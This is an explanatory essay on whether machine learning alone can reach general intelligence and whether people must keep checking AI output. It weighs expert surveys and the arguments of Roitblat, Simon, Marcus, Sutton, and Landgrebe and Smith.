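# Can machine learning alone reach general intelligence, and must people keep checking what it produces?

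## What exactly is in dispute?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which people supply examples and a measure of error, and a computer adjusts the program to reduce the error. Chatbots, image generators and driverless taxis depend on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could handle the full range of problems people handle. Researchers disagree over whether machine learning can produce such a system. This question often gets mixed up with two others: whether a system that learned from text can handle anything besides text, and whether people will always have to check what learned systems produce.

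### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Suppose a courier firm wants to estimate how long a parcel will take to arrive. Its training data are past deliveries, each with an input x (distance, weight, time of day) and the true answer y (the hours the parcel took). The model turns x into an estimate f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. An error measure, or loss, puts a number on the gap between estimate and truth, such as the squared difference. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n examples small:

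L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The standard method is gradient descent. The computer uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each parameter would raise the loss, moves every parameter a small step the other way, and repeats. Nobody writes a rule about parcels, but people do choose the inputs, the examples and the error measure. The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat bases his case against machine learning on its dependence on those choices.

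A large language model (LLM) applies the same procedure to text. The input is a passage, and the correct answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", the loss is about 0.22 when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Because the text itself supplies the answers, developers can train on enormous quantities of it without paying anyone to label it. The leading models now learn from images as well.

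Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score instead of a right answer. The model makes an attempt and receives a score, called a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is not limited to copying examples, since an attempt can score well even if nobody has written it before. In one common arrangement, the reward comes from a second model that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. A panel on the future of the field, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, described feedback from thousands of people as a major bottleneck because of its cost (AAAI, 2025). A verifiable reward avoids that expense where someone can write a program to compute it, such as a test suite or proof checker.

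A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will do well on new cases. A program that stored every past delivery and looked up the answer would have no training error, but it could not make a prediction for the next parcel. Developers therefore hold back some examples from training and measure the error on those. If the held-back examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the model will be used on, the measured error approaches the true average error as the number of held-back examples grows.

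That guarantee no longer holds once the source changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. A courier's model fitted to summer deliveries may do well on held-back summer deliveries but badly in the first week of snow, and it will still output a confident-looking number of hours. But if the pattern the model picked up also holds in winter, the estimates will stay good. We need evidence to know how often that happens.

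### "Machine learning alone"

"Machine learning alone" has two senses. In the strict sense, it means a trained model with nothing added. If asked to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, such a model has to produce the digits directly, token by token. In the broad sense, it means a trained model that also uses search, tools, memory or a proof checker. This model can write a line of code and have a computer do the multiplication.

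A researcher can reject the strict claim and accept the broad one. In the survey accompanying its report, AAAI asked how much of a system would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at half or more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as the view of over 60 percent of researchers, but only roughly 260 of the 475 respondents, slightly more than 55%, chose to take the questions on reasoning. "Half symbolic" is also hard to define for a language model that calls a proof checker, because there is no obvious way to work out the proportions of learning and logic in such a system.

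### What would count as general intelligence

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, gave an early standard for general intelligence in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." That range includes physical work, since people apply their minds to laying bricks and stitching wounds as well as to algebra.

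Many recent definitions are narrower. *New Survey*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes AGI as matching or exceeding human performance "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". FutureSearch, which tracks predictions about AI, requires that most "purely cognitive labor" be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than people offer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the strictest definition of this kind. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

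AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses a different threshold, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

A system might draft contracts, prove theorems and run a company's accounts better than nearly any professional, yet be unable to clear a table. It could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it would fail the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. Two people could therefore agree about what this system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. The second definition also requires machines to work "unaided", so a permanent need for people to correct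 their work would by itself rule out high-level machine intelligence. A standard that compares machines with professionals leaves more room for correction, since professionals have supervisors.

### Three separate claims

Critics of machine learning make at least three claims, and evidence for one often turns up as support for another.

- A limit on learning: current methods cannot reach AGI.
- A limit of text: what a system learns from text fails outside text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known critic of this kind.
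- A need for validation: learned systems need people to check, correct or approve their work constantly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's observation that successful AI systems in service mostly have a person in the loop, or do little harm when they fail, is often cited here.

People might need to check a machine's output even if machine learning alone could reach general intelligence. People are the standard for general intelligence, and they check each other's work all the time. Auditors review accounts, editors correct copy, and a second pilot monitors the first. The need for these checks shows that mistakes are possible and harmful, but not that whoever makes them lacks general intelligence.

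Conversely, a system can lack general intelligence and still not need people to check its output. A chess program that learned by playing against itself will never be general, but nobody needs to approve its moves.

Machine learning could work well even if text is a poor source to learn from. In its chapter on embodied AI (systems with a physical body), AAAI argues that an agent cannot learn how to act in the world by passively observing it through text or video. Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and watching without acting tends to reveal correlations when an agent needs to know causes. The same chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that perform at human level or better, and it points to reinforcement learning over very large numbers of trials, in simulation and in the physical world. So the panel accepts a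 version of the claim that text is limited, but not the claim that machine learning is. It objects more to passive learning than to text itself, so adding video would not resolve the objection.

Finally, learning could fall short for reasons that have nothing to do with text. The Decoder reports that the panel found current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack people's structured memory of past episodes. A model trained on vast amounts of video could still have all of these faults.

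The claims are related. If a system often encounters situations unlike its training data and cannot detect them, someone has to watch it. This conclusion depends on both conditions, and each can be tested.

### What people do for a learned system

"Human involvement" covers at least five jobs. A driverless taxi service shows them side by side:

1. Framing the problem. Engineers decide that the task is to carry passengers within a certain district, and how heavily a hard stop should count against a quick arrival.
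2. Supplying training data or feedback. Drivers record journeys, and annotators mark the cyclists in the footage.
3. Checking outputs. Reviewers go through recorded trips and look for manoeuvres that were wrong even though nothing went amiss.
4. Rescuing the system. A taxi stops at an unexpected road closure, and a remote assistant tells it which way to go round.
5. Authorising its goals. The company and its regulator decide where the taxis may operate and whose instructions they must follow.

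These jobs can disappear at different times and for different reasons. The chess program that teaches itself still needed people to write down the rules and make winning the goal, but then it needed no examples of human play and no one to check its moves. When a machine can recognise that it is stuck and call for help, rescue is easier to organise than checking, because a reviewer has to find mistakes that raised no alarm. Authorisation might outlast the other jobs, since even a taxi that never made an error would still need someone with the authority to decide where to send it.

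### How opinion divides

The most quoted figure comes from a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students; 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research.

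That wording is narrower than many readers suppose, because scaling up means using the same methods with more data and computing power. Someone who expects a new learning algorithm to reach general intelligence would also have answered "unlikely", so we cannot count all of the 76% as believing that learning has a limit. The wording also covers all current approaches, while The Decoder's headline mentions only language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the figure as 76% of 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% took the questions on embodied AI. The number who answered the AGI question may therefore be well below 475.

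The panel's members disagreed about the state of the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, regarded the vast investment in scaling as misplaced, according to TechSpot. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, because perception lags a year or two behind the technology. If Kautz is right, answers from early 2025 partly describe the systems of 2023. They also predate all models released in 2026.

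A later survey found a more even split. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results: 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The 52.4% can't be read as a fall from the earlier 76%, because the question was different, the definition covered only intellectual tasks, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Some answers are also inconsistent, since 22.3% said AGI already exists but only 19.4% said current methods are enough to build it.

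When AGI will arrive is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. These dates don't show how the panellists expect AGI to arrive. A forecaster could name 2050 because two decades leave time to invent new methods.

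The same panel had trouble forecasting progress over a much shorter period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Experts expected the best figure at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is one measure on one kind of work, but it fits Kautz's complaint about lagging perception.

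The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey, which was sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would keep an occupation from being automatable, so the wording probably explains most of the 56-year gap. The AI Impacts researchers say the cause is unclear. Oddly, the 2042 date is also earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, which covers only non-physical work.

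O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys of this kind treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. This criticism is persuasive when applied to the dates. FutureSearch notes that two prominent forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their estimates later during 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

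Expert panels that offer a judgement without a date have their own weakness, which is that their memberships overlap. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the five-yearly assessment that a Stanford-based study published in November 2026. The study's 12 panellists conclude that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years and is now running short of new, high-quality data and affordable computing power. They expect smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase. Their conclusion is about supplies and costs, and all three remedies could still be machine learning. The assessment is also not fully independent of the earlier AAAI report, because Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the Stanford panel, also sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, another Stanford panellist, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

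Opinion on the other two claims is much harder to find. Among the 31% who chose to answer the AAAI questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than that text cannot suffice. The evidence of opinion on validation is only indirect. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked thousands of researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, 4.0% named its performance, including confident errors, and 9.9% named incorrect or inappropriate use by people.

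## Do learned systems depend on people to design them and frame their problems?

Herbert Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence in machine learning lies in the choices people make before training starts. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that current generative models cannot reach AGI because people do the hard part of every problem for them. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

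### Roitblat's argument

Roitblat adopts Simon and Newell's broad standard for general intelligence and adds that people handle different kinds of problems. A well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution, a space of possible states that includes the start and the goal, and a set of moves from one state to another. Solving it means finding a path through that space. In chess, the states are board positions, the rules give the moves, and checkmate is the goal. Training a neural network has the same form, because each setting of the parameters is a state, each small adjustment is a move, and the loss shows whether the move helped.

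Ill-structured problems lack some or all of this. One of Roitblat's examples is flooding in Venice, which people could address by, for example, putting barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, raising the city, or cutting carbon emissions. There is no fixed list of moves, the effects may take years to appear, and nobody can check definitively whether the answer was right. Much of the work is deciding which problem to solve. Roitblat says that when developers apply AI to a problem like this, a person usually simplifies it into a well-structured one first, and solving the simplified version may not solve the original.

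Roitblat gives an example from computer vision. A Bongard problem consists of two sets of six simple drawings, and the solver has to name a feature that every drawing in one set has and every drawing in the other lacks. The feature could be any visual relation, so there is no fixed list of answers. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev got a deep learning network to do reasonably well on a modified version of the task. He first trained the network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, such as circles and quadrangles. The network then only had to choose which of two images belonged with the first set. Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for the result because he had turned an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one.

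Roitblat then lists 17 things that people contribute to a generative model. They fall into three groups:

- Design: the number of layers, the types of layer, the connection patterns, the activation functions (which determine each unit's output), the number of attention heads (components that relate parts of a text to each other), the context size, and the representation of words as tokens and vectors.
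- Training: the data, the training task, the regimen for each layer, the optimisation method, the measures of progress, human feedback, and the rules for changing parameters in response to that feedback.
- Use: the selection of problems, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

He contrasts these with the machine's one contribution, adjusting parameters by gradient descent. He concludes that models this dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent."

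Roitblat's point about general intelligence is well argued. People choose representations and frame problems, so a system that handles the full range of human problems would have to do both. The conclusion about autonomy does not follow, because people can design every detail of a system that then runs without them, as they did with the chess program that learned from its own games. To show that a system cannot act independently, Roitblat would need evidence about how it behaves once it is running.

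The count of 17 to one is also misleading. Roitblat lists the number, type and connection of layers separately, but he puts everything the model learns into a single entry. In a large model, that entry covers billions of numbers, and whatever the model can do with grammar or chemistry depends on them. He also counts choices that developers make once together with help that users give every time. Nobody chooses a new number of layers when a model moves from drafting contracts to fixing code. Roitblat answers that people have cast all these tasks as continuing text, so the model is solving the same problem each time. But if one framing covers so many tasks, each new task needs much less framing than it used to.

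Users do have to keep supplying prompts. Roitblat cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model alone with doctors, some of whom could use a language model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the standalone model, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat therefore attributes the difference in results to the quality of the prompts. This is a fair objection to calling the model "standalone". However, a good prompt can be reused for the next patient, so the model depends on people much less than it would if every diagnosis needed an expert.

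### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat's strongest examples are insight problems, in which the solver makes no visible progress until they see the problem differently. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), which tests language models on Japanese riddles, describes how people usually reach an impasse and then suddenly restructure the problem, such as by dropping an assumption it never required.

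His main example is a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two squares. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares, the area of 31 dominoes. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining squares.

Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, which always have different colours, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 black squares and 31 red ones. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if both were red, removing them leaves 32 black squares and 30 red ones.

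Someone who misses this could try one arrangement after another. Roitblat notes that there are over 12 million ways to cover the full board, and that a brute-force answer for one board would not help with a larger one. The colouring argument settles boards of other sizes immediately. He borrows a comparison from Simon and the psychologist Craig Kaplan, in which a person gropes for a diamond in a dark room, then decides to look for the light switch. According to Roitblat, current models can use either approach but cannot switch between them unless their designers built in both. A chatbot can reproduce the colouring proof, but only because people have published it.

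Ordinary algorithms do better on this puzzle than Roitblat allows. If each square is treated as a point, and two points are joined whenever a domino could cover both, a standard matching algorithm can find the largest number of dominoes that fit without overlapping. It stays practical on large boards. For the mutilated board the maximum is 30, and covering the board would take 31. The algorithm also gives the right answer for some shapes that cannot be covered even though they have equal numbers of each colour, where counting colours fails. Somebody had to notice that the puzzle could be expressed as matching, so Roitblat is right about the value of a good representation. But he also says that no step-by-step procedure can solve insight problems, and his own example contradicts this.

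Computers have also helped people find a new argument for the same puzzle. Heule, Kiesl and Biere, in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), worked on SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. The puzzle takes these solvers exponentially longer as the board grows, and the colouring idea is hard for automated methods to discover. The researchers found another short argument, based on exchanging patterns of dominoes, that is much easier to compute. For example, two dominoes side by side cover the same block of four squares whether they lie flat or upright, so a proof can rule out one arrangement without affecting whether the puzzle has a solution. The discovery depended on both the researchers and one of their own tools, which produced the proofs in which they recognised the general idea.

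Psychologists also disagree over whether insight is a special process. *What makes an insight problem?* acknowledges that theories of thinking as information processing have made little progress in explaining insight, with the exception of Kaplan and Simon's work on the mutilated checkerboard. Kaplan and Simon explained people's solutions through heuristics, or rules of thumb, that narrow down what the solver considers. If they are right, finding an insight is also a kind of search, and a machine might be able to carry it out.

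Experiments on whether language models can change how they represent a problem give mixed results. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle that replaces the usual names of objects and actions with unrelated words. Models trained only to follow instructions solve almost none of these puzzles. In reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, the researchers found that the internal representations gradually came to reflect each word's role in the puzzle. Inserting these refined representations early in the reasoning improved accuracy, which suggests that the change helps the models solve the puzzle. Roitblat, in a 2020 book quoted in TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021), calls it "incorrect" to say that deep networks learn their own representations, because the structure of the network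 determines which ones it can form. That structure does set limits, but this experiment shows a model forming useful representations that nobody wrote for it.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a search for cases where a model changed its approach partway through a crossword clue, a mathematics problem or a sliding-block puzzle. Such changes were rare and usually came with lower accuracy. They may not have caused the errors, since a model may change its approach mainly when it is already going wrong, but they rarely corrected a failing attempt. The experiment used Qwen2.5 and Llama models, which are far behind the best systems of 2026.

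Newer models also have difficulty when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. We cannot assume that they would fail in the same way if given more time to reason.

### Simon's opposite conclusion

Roitblat takes the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. But Simon used it to argue that AI did not need a new kind of mechanism. He gave six conditions, and a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them:

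1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. A problem space can represent the start, the goal and every other state the solver might reach or consider.
3. It can also represent the moves between those states.
4. It can represent any knowledge the solver might gain about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
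6. All of this requires only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Even chess fails some of these conditions. A best move exists, but no machine can calculate it in practice, so a chess program has to maximise an approximate score. The opponent's replies also keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move and ill structured over a whole game, and that there is "no real boundary" between the two kinds of problem.

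Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The architect begins with a budget and a few requirements, but has no definite test for a good design and no complete list of possible forms and materials. Thinking about a house reminds the architect that it needs a roof and heating, and thinking about heating brings up the temperature it must maintain and the fuels available. The architect knows how to solve each of these small problems. Simon therefore proposed combining an ordinary problem solver with a memory that keeps adding constraints and options as the work proceeds, so that the whole problem never has to be laid out in advance.

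Simon said that AI programs of his time lacked "a very large long-term memory" that could repeatedly change the problem in this way. Language models now have something close to it, since they are trained on enormous amounts of text and can bring up relevant considerations as they write. This makes Simon's proposal more plausible than it was in 1973.

It does not fully answer Roitblat, because people wrote the text. Simon also recognised that a solver tends to fit new information into the structures it already has. Recalling that houses need heating is very different from proposing, as Einstein did, that mass and energy are equivalent. Roitblat's argument is therefore most convincing for problems that need a new concept, and much weaker for ordinary design problems, which make up most ill-structured problems.

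### Hybrids and the bitter lesson

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI should combine deep learning with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules. A rule such as x + 0 = x works for every number, while a network that learned from examples may give the right answer only for numbers like those it has seen.

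Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he pointed out that researchers on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did much better as computing power grew. Sutton therefore argued that developers should build systems that can make discoveries themselves, rather than build in what people have already discovered. If he is right, many of the human contributions Roitblat lists are temporary.

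Even so, Sutton doubts that language models are the answer. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people say, lack a real goal and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Sutton and Roitblat both object to how much language models take from people. Sutton wants a different kind of learning, while Roitblat thinks the necessary methods have yet to be invented.

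Systems that learn from experience have also needed plenty of human help. TechTalks cites OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2 through reinforcement learning after its designers simplified the rules and reduced the number of playable characters.

Marcus argued in 2025 that language models that write code or call a proof checker vindicate the hybrid approach. He is right that these systems are hybrids, because a proof checker applies explicit rules and its verdict does not depend on anything the model has learned. They are evidence that machine learning strictly alone is not enough, at least for work that needs exact results. But they do not show that developers have to build symbolic reasoning into the model itself, because the model learns to write the proof and the checker can be a standard program that mathematicians already use. These systems support Marcus's view that symbolic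 tools are useful, but they count against him if he means that AI needs a fundamentally different architecture.

Roitblat would object in either case. He told TechTalks that hybrid systems and the other approaches then under discussion "all still involve navigating within a pre-structured space", and that none of them explains where the space comes from. Somebody still has to decide which theorem is worth proving, even if a proof checker can confirm that the proof is correct.

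### Can AI systems do research?

Research is a good test of Roitblat's argument because researchers have to find questions as well as answer them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its own AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The exact figure deserves caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and the work took place under human supervision, but only a very large error could explain the whole increase. The figure doesn't show who decided that the work was worth doing.

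In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This is close to what Roitblat would predict, since the agents could carry out the work but could not yet turn it into research that experts accept. However, two cases cannot establish a general limit, and people who have already answered a question may be demanding judges of someone else's answer.

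Mathematics offers a cleaner test, since a proof is either correct or not. The research organisation Epoch AI includes a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in its FrontierMath project, and a model solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. That is a low success rate, but any success matters because Roitblat wrote that models would not be able to solve insight problems with no known answer. Unless solutions to these two were already in the literature, a model has solved problems whose answers nobody had given it. It is harder to say whether they required insight, since some open problems need only patience or an unusual combination of known techniques. Because the budget was fixed, a longer run might also solve more.

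Erdős's problems came with precise statements and a definite test for success, and Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions, so neither test measured whether a system could find a worthwhile problem for itself. Researchers have begun to study a smaller part of this ability, which is restating a problem that has already been chosen. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) observes that work on problem solving by language models usually leaves the problem statement unchanged. It examines when restating a problem helps, whether by breaking it into clearer parts, treating it as another type of task or removing incidental details. The experiment's rules keep the answer out of the restatement. Success would show that machines can help to frame a problem, although a person would still have chosen it.

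### People inherit structure too

People do not start from nothing either. Roitblat himself writes in his 2020 book that human brains evolved over millions of years to recognise faces and judge distances without apparent effort. Schools then give children problems that other people have framed and methods that took centuries to develop. Roitblat's examples of insight include Einstein's physics and backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers. He says several people developed backpropagation over time. Few people ever produce ideas like these. If relying on inherited abilities and methods ruled out general intelligence, nearly all people would lack it too.

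Roitblat could reply that teachers are people too, and that humanity as a whole framed its own problems without an outside intelligence, while machines still rely on us. This is a good reply. Instead of asking whether one model could manage without inheriting anything, we should ask whether AI systems could keep finding and framing new problems if people stopped supplying them. None of the research results above tests this.

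Evolution also shows that a process that does not understand any problem can produce the ability to frame problems. So the simplicity of gradient descent does not prove that the systems it produces can do only simple work. But evolution had an entire world and an immense amount of time to work with, so its success does not show whether training on human text would be enough.

The dependence is already shrinking in some areas. Developers have for years used automated search to choose network designs, and verifiable rewards can replace some human feedback. People still define the range of designs to search and decide what to reward. Roitblat would count this as the same dependence, but in practice it is smaller because each human decision now covers far more of the machine's work.

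Roitblat leaves open whether this dependence on people is permanent. He told TechTalks that the flaws of AI tend to come from its creators and that he expected them to improve over time. In 2025 he wrote that general intelligence may be achievable, but only with inventions and discoveries that are very difficult to predict. His argument is about current methods, and a claim that no future form of machine learning could overcome the dependence would need a separate proof.

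## Is there a proof that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence?

A proof that machine learning can never reach general intelligence would go further than Roitblat's argument, because it would also cover methods nobody has invented yet. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith believe they have such a proof, based on the mathematics of systems that never settle into a pattern. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues offer a different one, based on how long some problems take to solve. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes the narrower claim that watching the world cannot reveal what would happen if someone changed it.

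*Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) does not prove that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence. It ranks learning machines on a scale from 0 to 6, finds none at the top two levels, and concludes that human intelligence is not computable. But a machine at those levels could still be possible even though nobody had built one by 2019.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes several kinds of limits. A task might be impossible for any computer, or possible but take far too long. A neural network might be unable to represent the solution, or able to represent it but unable to learn it from a realistic amount of data. He finds that many arguments against language models are about what a network can learn, even when they appear to claim something stronger.

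### A world that does not repeat itself

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their earlier book, which is that AGI is "mathematically impossible". Their argument has three premises:

- Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. The parts of this system affect each other, its behaviour depends on context, and it keeps evolving, so no fixed list covers all the states it could be in.
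- A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does.
- Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past cannot supply an adequate model.

Mathematicians call a process ergodic if following a single run of it for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible runs. If X(t) is some quantity at time t, and E[X] is its average across all runs, then for almost every run:

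(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example of an ergodic process is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, one molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so its history matches a snapshot of all the molecules. In a non-ergodic process, what an observer sees along one path can depend on where the path started and what has happened since.

They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how far the two averages can differ. The player tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

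Average growth per round: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

Typical growth per round: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

The average across all players rises by 5% a round. But in the long run a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so that player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the average across all possible outcomes is about £13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 52p. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

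Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through two measures of error. Empirical risk is the familiar average loss on the examples that developers have. True risk is the average loss over the whole distribution D that the cases come from:

True risk: R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here f is the model and ℓ is the loss. Empirical risk on held-out examples reliably estimates true risk only if later cases also come from D. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution. A low test error would then not guarantee good performance on later cases.

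### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that changes it is the same in every round, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds would learn the two multipliers and how often each one comes up. It could then calculate both averages and the odds of any result.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack this kind of regularity. This reply changes the obstacle from non-ergodicity to an absence of recurring patterns. They would have to establish that absence separately, since a non-ergodic process can still be full of patterns.

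Ergodicity does not protect a model from distribution shift either. Weather that repeated exactly the same cycle every year would be ergodic, but the courier's summer model could still fail in winter.

Even when the distribution changes, the damage depends on how much it changes. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of familiar cases, and 5% of later cases are of a completely new kind. Its overall error rate will be 6.9% if it gets every new case wrong and 1.9% if it gets them all right. Nobody can guarantee the lower rate in advance, but that doesn't mean the model is certain to fail. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that new situations share too little with old ones for any machine to handle them.

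This is hard to show because people are intelligent and live in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But a surgeon who meets an unfamiliar injury has years of training in anatomy and a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. The surgeon can manage only if the injury has enough in common with earlier cases, and in that case there is a pattern that a machine might also learn.

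In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) makes a related point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Learning from the past works only if the universe happens to have suitable regularities, so anyone who claims that it cannot work in our universe needs evidence about our universe, which a definition of ergodicity does not provide.

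Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, which is that fresh tests that developers cannot optimise for will show that models cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long prompt is a sequence that no model has seen before, and models answer many such prompts correctly. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge measurable progress on tests designed to keep their questions out of the training data. The prediction would be more plausible if it concerned new kinds of situation, but then they would have to say how new a situation has to be.

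### Why a network or a simulated brain does not settle it

Some supporters of AGI have mathematical arguments of their own. The universal approximation theorem concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which means one layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε above zero. There is a network g such that:

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K, where g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

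A, b and C hold the network's adjustable numbers, and σ is its activation function, which can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why the universal approximation theorem does not show that AGI is achievable. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. It covers only a bounded region of inputs, whereas situations keep arising outside any region chosen in advance. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that such a function exists for human behaviour.

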